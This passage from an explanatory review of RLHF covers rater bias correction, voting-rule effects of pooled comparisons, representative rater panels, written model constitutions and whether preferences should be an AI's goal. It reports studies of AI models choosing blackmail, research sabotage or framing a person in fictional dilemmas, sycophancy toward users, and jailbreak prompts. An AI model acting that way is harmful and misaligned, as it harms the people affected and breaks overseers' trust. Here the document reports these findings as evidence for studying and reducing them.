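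D depends on both the question and the answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids the mistake about Linda keeps full influence. A method that marked down every tricky question would discard that rater's answer along with the mistaken ones.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. They simulated human raters by marking the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of comparisons. They then trained a reward model and used it to train a language model. Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly.

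| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct answers after ordinary training | Correct answers after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When the training data had three biased choices for each correct one, ordinary training produced a model that was wrong almost all the time, though only 75% of the choices favored the wrong answers. Reweighting the comparisons reversed this result and hardly changed accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness. Giving every comparison the same lower weight did not help, because the biased choices still outnumbered the correct ones.

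The method works only where the judge recognises the bias. Compared with ordinary training, it raised correct answers by over 80 points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge spotted more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that the judge spotted less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the kinds where the judge tended to identify the wrong answer as the biased one, and reversed its verdicts there. They compared their method with fixed and random weights, so the results don't show whether the raters' choices add anything to the judge's verdicts.

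Biases towards flattery, length and formatting are harder to correct this way, because few such comparisons have a known correct answer. An AI judge may also have the same bias as the raters. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, would be poor at detecting a bias towards bold type, because it has a strong one itself.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model overrule people's stated choices risks paternalism, but say they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a reasonable defence for the Linda puzzle, where one answer is wrong under probability theory. It doesn't help with a rater who likes comforting answers, because choices alone can't separate a person's values from their errors. A developer would first have to decide how much comfort an answer should offer.

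## Proposals on whose preferences should count

A developer could decide alone how comforting an answer should be, ask people who know more, or let the public decide. Each option gives raters a different role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes all three. Raters can stand in for the developer, applying its standards to more answers than its staff have time to read. They can give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have a say in the decision, so that their choices count, like votes, because of who they are.

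| Rater's job | Who should do it | What counts as a bias | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand in for the developer | People who judge as the developer would | Any regular departure from the developer's view | Noise |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Anything that leads them away from the truth | Somebody is wrong |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of those views | A leaning that the community doesn't share | Part of the answer |
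| Have a say | A representative group, ideally chosen at random | Pressure that stops them from judging for themselves | A conflict to settle fairly |

Suppose a rater marks down an answer for quoting a swear word from a song. If the rater is standing in for a company that doesn't mind swearing, the choice is a mistake and the company can overrule it. If the company wants to know what the public finds offensive, the choice misleads it only if the rater is stricter than the public. If the rater belongs to a panel that helps decide what counts as offensive, the company should accept the choice even if it disagrees, as long as the rater's view of offensiveness is reasonable.

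Developers seldom tell raters which of these jobs they are doing. Coyne classes InstructGPT's raters as stand-ins, because OpenAI screened them for agreement with its researchers. Anthropic's early RLHF work was closer to collecting evidence, because Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. For the third job, Coyne cites "jury learning", which models each rater separately and lets the developer choose which groups decide, and in what proportions. Jury learning is a weak example because Coyne's own standard requires a representative group whose authority the developer accepts, and a developer that picks the jury still controls the result.

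Confusing these jobs can also mislead the public. If a company removes raters who disagree with its staff and then presents the result as the public's values, it appears to share responsibility for decisions it made itself. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering".

Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for separate questions. People with medical knowledge would check a drug dose, a representative sample would judge whether a lyric is offensive, and a panel with real authority would decide whether a model should take sides in a political dispute. The company could set the tone itself. But somebody still has to sort the questions and decide what happens when, for example, the more accurate answer is also the more offensive one. Coyne replies that any single score already contains such trade-offs, and that the same three roles apply to the question of who should set them. That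 is true, but somebody would still have to decide how to assign the roles for that question.

### How pooled comparisons choose a winner

Training has to combine raters' choices, whatever job they have. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks answers by average win rate. This is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking method is the Borda count from voting theory.

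For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B comes first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B and A would come first without C. Training enlarges the difference. If raters compare every pair equally often, B's fitted score is about 0.305 higher than A's. After training at β = 10, a base model that had given all three answers equally often would give B 95% of the time. If C had never been an option, the model would give A 98% of the time.

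*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. Training stops adjusting the score of an answer y when its predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = average over y′ of P(y ≻ y′)

The left-hand side rises whenever the answer's score r(y) rises, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score.

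In the example, every rater puts C directly below B, so C could be a clumsier version of the same answer. Language models often express one idea in several ways, and the number of versions that happen to be in the data can change which idea wins. The Borda count can also reward bland answers, because it favours answers that everyone finds acceptable over answers that many people love and others dislike.

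Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training. This changes the voting rule from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, though developers may see it as removing noise. The Copeland rule ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, so A, which wins both of its contests in the example, would come first.

Neither rule depends on how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off customers. Most of these customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that reading about the grants lowers the benefit by 1 point for 80% of students and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Mentioning the grants then raises the average benefit by 3.2 points but wins only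 20% of comparisons. A model that mentioned them half the time before training would do so 6% of the time after training at β = 2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also point out that giving less weight to intense preferences can help prevent a few people with extreme views from having too much influence.

Raters who understand the Borda count can exploit it. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to like B least, B's win rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would win with 0.6. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

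### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, much as σ does. A wide curve means that the answer's score depends on something the reward model can't see, such as who the rater was or what instructions they had. To measure this over a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

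r² = variance of μ across answers / (variance of μ across answers + average of s²)

An r² of 1 would mean that nothing hidden affects the scores. The researchers tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half. It was 0.53 when they combined the halves without recording which was which, so the method had detected the conflict between the two sets of instructions.

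They then tried it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A second version of their method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores, did worse, at 32.1%, when they used each answer's average score. When they used a score near the bottom of each answer's range, the rate fell to 13.4%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2% with either score, two points below the ordinary reward model's.

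Using the lowest plausible score makes sense for dangerous requests, where one serious objection should be enough to rule out an answer. Using it for every request would penalise any answer that divides people and make a model even blander. In the Pell Grants example, the method could show the developer that students disagree, but not that the students who want the information need it badly, because the comparisons don't record how much anyone needs it.

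### Wider rater pools and explicit voting rules

If training is already a kind of election, developers could choose the voters and the voting rule deliberately. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that they should, and that voting theory can help them decide who should give feedback, what form it should take, and how to combine it.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* provides some of the best evidence that it matters whose preferences a model is trained on. The researchers used a lottery to pick a panel of 145 PRISM raters who, as a group, matched American adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. Each panel member had equal influence, however many comparisons they had made. The researchers trained some Llama models on the panel's choices and others on the full pool's, then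 judged them against 75 principles drawn from the views of a separate, representative group of Americans. The models trained on the panel's choices ranked first under all six ways of combining the results, and the effect was larger for larger models.

Some of this gain may arise only because people chosen to resemble Americans agree with Americans, whereas PRISM's full pool came from 75 countries. Models trained on PRISM's representative American sample also did better than those trained on the full pool, which supports this explanation.

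A representative panel still needs a voting rule, and majority voting doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows.

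*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes reflecting each group's preferences in proportion to the group's size. In the 60–40 example, this could mean giving A 60% of the time and B 40%. That would be fair for a matter of taste, such as recommending coffee or tea, but if 40% of raters get a medical question wrong, the model could give their wrong answer 40% of the time.

The reward model must also be able to represent the raters' combined preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that standard training can make some reward models rank one answer above another that every rater preferred. The proof covers models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, as LAION's image predictor does. Elections also have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can always write another answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*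 (2026) notes that the model itself changes as developers collect more data.

Even a representative group of raters can be wrong together. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that if most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a model trained on their choices will almost certainly cause harm. For judgements about harm, they suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, who also tend to know more about it. In serious disagreements, a developer could even follow the person who objects most strongly. That would protect minorities but also let one person block an answer that helps everyone else.

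### A model for each user

Fitting a model to each user avoids the need for a vote. This is most attractive for matters of taste. Some PRISM participants asked for longer answers and others for shorter ones, and separate models could satisfy both.

A personal model works less well when its answers affect people other than its user. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, which uses the example of an assistant for scientific reviewers, borrows a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A reviewer may want to read papers on machine learning, which concerns their own work, but may also want junior colleagues to get the tedious papers. Sen calls the second preference "nosy" because it concerns other people's work. A personal model that served both preferences would help its user but disadvantage other people.

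A personal model would also learn from users who rate answers to their own questions, the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy. The model's influence on those users makes the problem worse. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which people repeatedly asked an AI model whether their spending, dating or career choices were all right. The model told them what they "should" and "must" do, and users often adopted its standards as their own. A developer who then fitted a model to these users would be training it on preferences that a model had helped to create.

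A system that learns what someone wants also learns a great deal about them. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system for inferring people's motives from their behaviour, warns that others could use such systems for surveillance or persuasion. It recommends asking for explicit consent and suggests letting users edit what the system proposes. People who decline, or who give little feedback, might get a worse model. In an illustration from Stanford, where an assistant learns most from the people who use it most, one group's 10% advantage grows to 40% after 15 rounds.

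### Written principles

Developers can also write down how a model should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. It runs to about 20,000 words, according to Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). OpenAI has published and revised its own Model Spec since 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that a public framework lets people understand and criticise the company's approach. Such a framework also makes failures easier to identify. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for whether OpenAI's models follow the text. Nobody can run such tests against a preference for long answers that exists only in thousands of raters' choices.

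The main objection is that the companies write the rules. The constitution's named authors are mostly Anthropic staff, along with "several Claude models", and outside reviewers commented on the document. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed the text in response to some of the disagreements. In Coyne's terms, these people gave evidence about public opinion but did not have a say, because OpenAI decided which changes to make. Coyne also discusses "collective constitutional AI", in which an outside group chosen to be representative supplies the principles. The 75 principles used to test the sortition panel came from a project of this kind.

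Even a text written by the public would need interpretation. Coyne notes that when an AI judge applies a principle, the designers have chosen the words, but the judge gets their meaning from its pre-training. The judge's biases can therefore affect how it reads the text.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this interpretation can matter. In fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. Choosing the examples with the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. Examples in which Claude also explained its ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%.

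The most efficient training data involved a different situation, in which a user faced the dilemma and asked Claude for advice. Claude drafted each answer, compared it with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test, and it also improved behaviour on a broader audit. Without the rewriting, the trained model took the harmful option 19% of the time, compared with about 1% with it. People led the writing of the constitution, but Claude decided what it required in each conversation, and the next model learned from Claude's interpretation.

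Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also carried over to new situations. In one test, it reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first learn about different written specifications. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since the same examples of behaviour are compatible with many sets of values and the text can indicate which to learn.

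Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited range of situations. They also found that a trained model could give one answer when asked what Claude believes and another when asked what it believes itself. The results show that a model can learn widely shared principles from a text, such as that an AI shouldn't blackmail people. They don't show that a text can settle questions on which people disagree, where a model's reading of a vague phrase would matter most.

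Courts face a similar problem with national constitutions, but judges are usually independent of the people who wrote the text. Anthropic writes its AI model's constitution, trains the model that interprets it, and designs many of the tests.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are useful evidence of what people value, but that an AI system should not make satisfying them its goal, whether they are one person's or everyone's. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and those preferences change over time and between situations. Sometimes people can't say which of two options is better.

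Raters often judge answers against a standard rather than by personal preference. Someone who picks the more harmless of two answers may not enjoy it more. The wording of the question matters too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but that wouldn't show that they would think it right after considering the law and the writers' interests.

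A well-known argument for satisfying everyone's preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that all people and the AI system meet the usual conditions for rational choice, that they share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Harsanyi's theorem says that the system must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

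Here Uᵢ(x) is how good outcome x is for person i, and wᵢ is that person's weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt both that people meet these conditions and that anyone can compare one person's utility with another's. But even someone who accepts the theorem has little reason to accept ordinary RLHF, because pooled comparisons give the Borda count, which can rank answers differently from the weighted sum, as the Pell Grant example shows.

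They propose that each AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A good assistant would admit that it may not know what a person wants. It would help them make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best, and it would refuse to harm others.

An obvious objection is that this is paternalistic, because someone other than the user decides what good help is. Coyne raises the same concern about leaving decisions to developers. An alternative is to follow what people would want if they were rational and well informed. The IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, calls these ideal preferences and distinguishes them from the revealed preferences in people's choices. But somebody has to guess what the ideal preferences are, and choices alone can't confirm the guess. *Adaptive Capitulation*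 (2026) describes the dilemma in responding to users in distress. Overriding their requests undermines their autonomy, while doing whatever they ask neglects a duty of care.

The charge of paternalism is weak when the choice came from a paid rater. A developer who corrects for raters' liking for bold type isn't overriding the people who will read the answers, because they never made that choice. Leaving the bias in place would impose the raters' taste on those readers.

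The charge is stronger when users choose for themselves, but it also depends on what the assistant does. Telling someone they may be wrong about a quarrel leaves them free to ignore the assistant, while refusing to help them write an angry message takes away an option. Stanford suggests overriding a preference only if it seriously harms others, if it formed under bad conditions such as fatigue or manipulation, or if many people acting on it would cause collective harm. The developer should then explain the decision and allow an appeal. These limits are sensible, but someone must still decide when a user is too tired or too easily led for their stated preference to count.

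Negotiated standards would be less open to the charge, because the people affected would have agreed to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that real agreement may be impossible, and suggest that systems could then follow rules people would hypothetically accept. But if a company works out alone what everyone would accept, its users have no more say than before.
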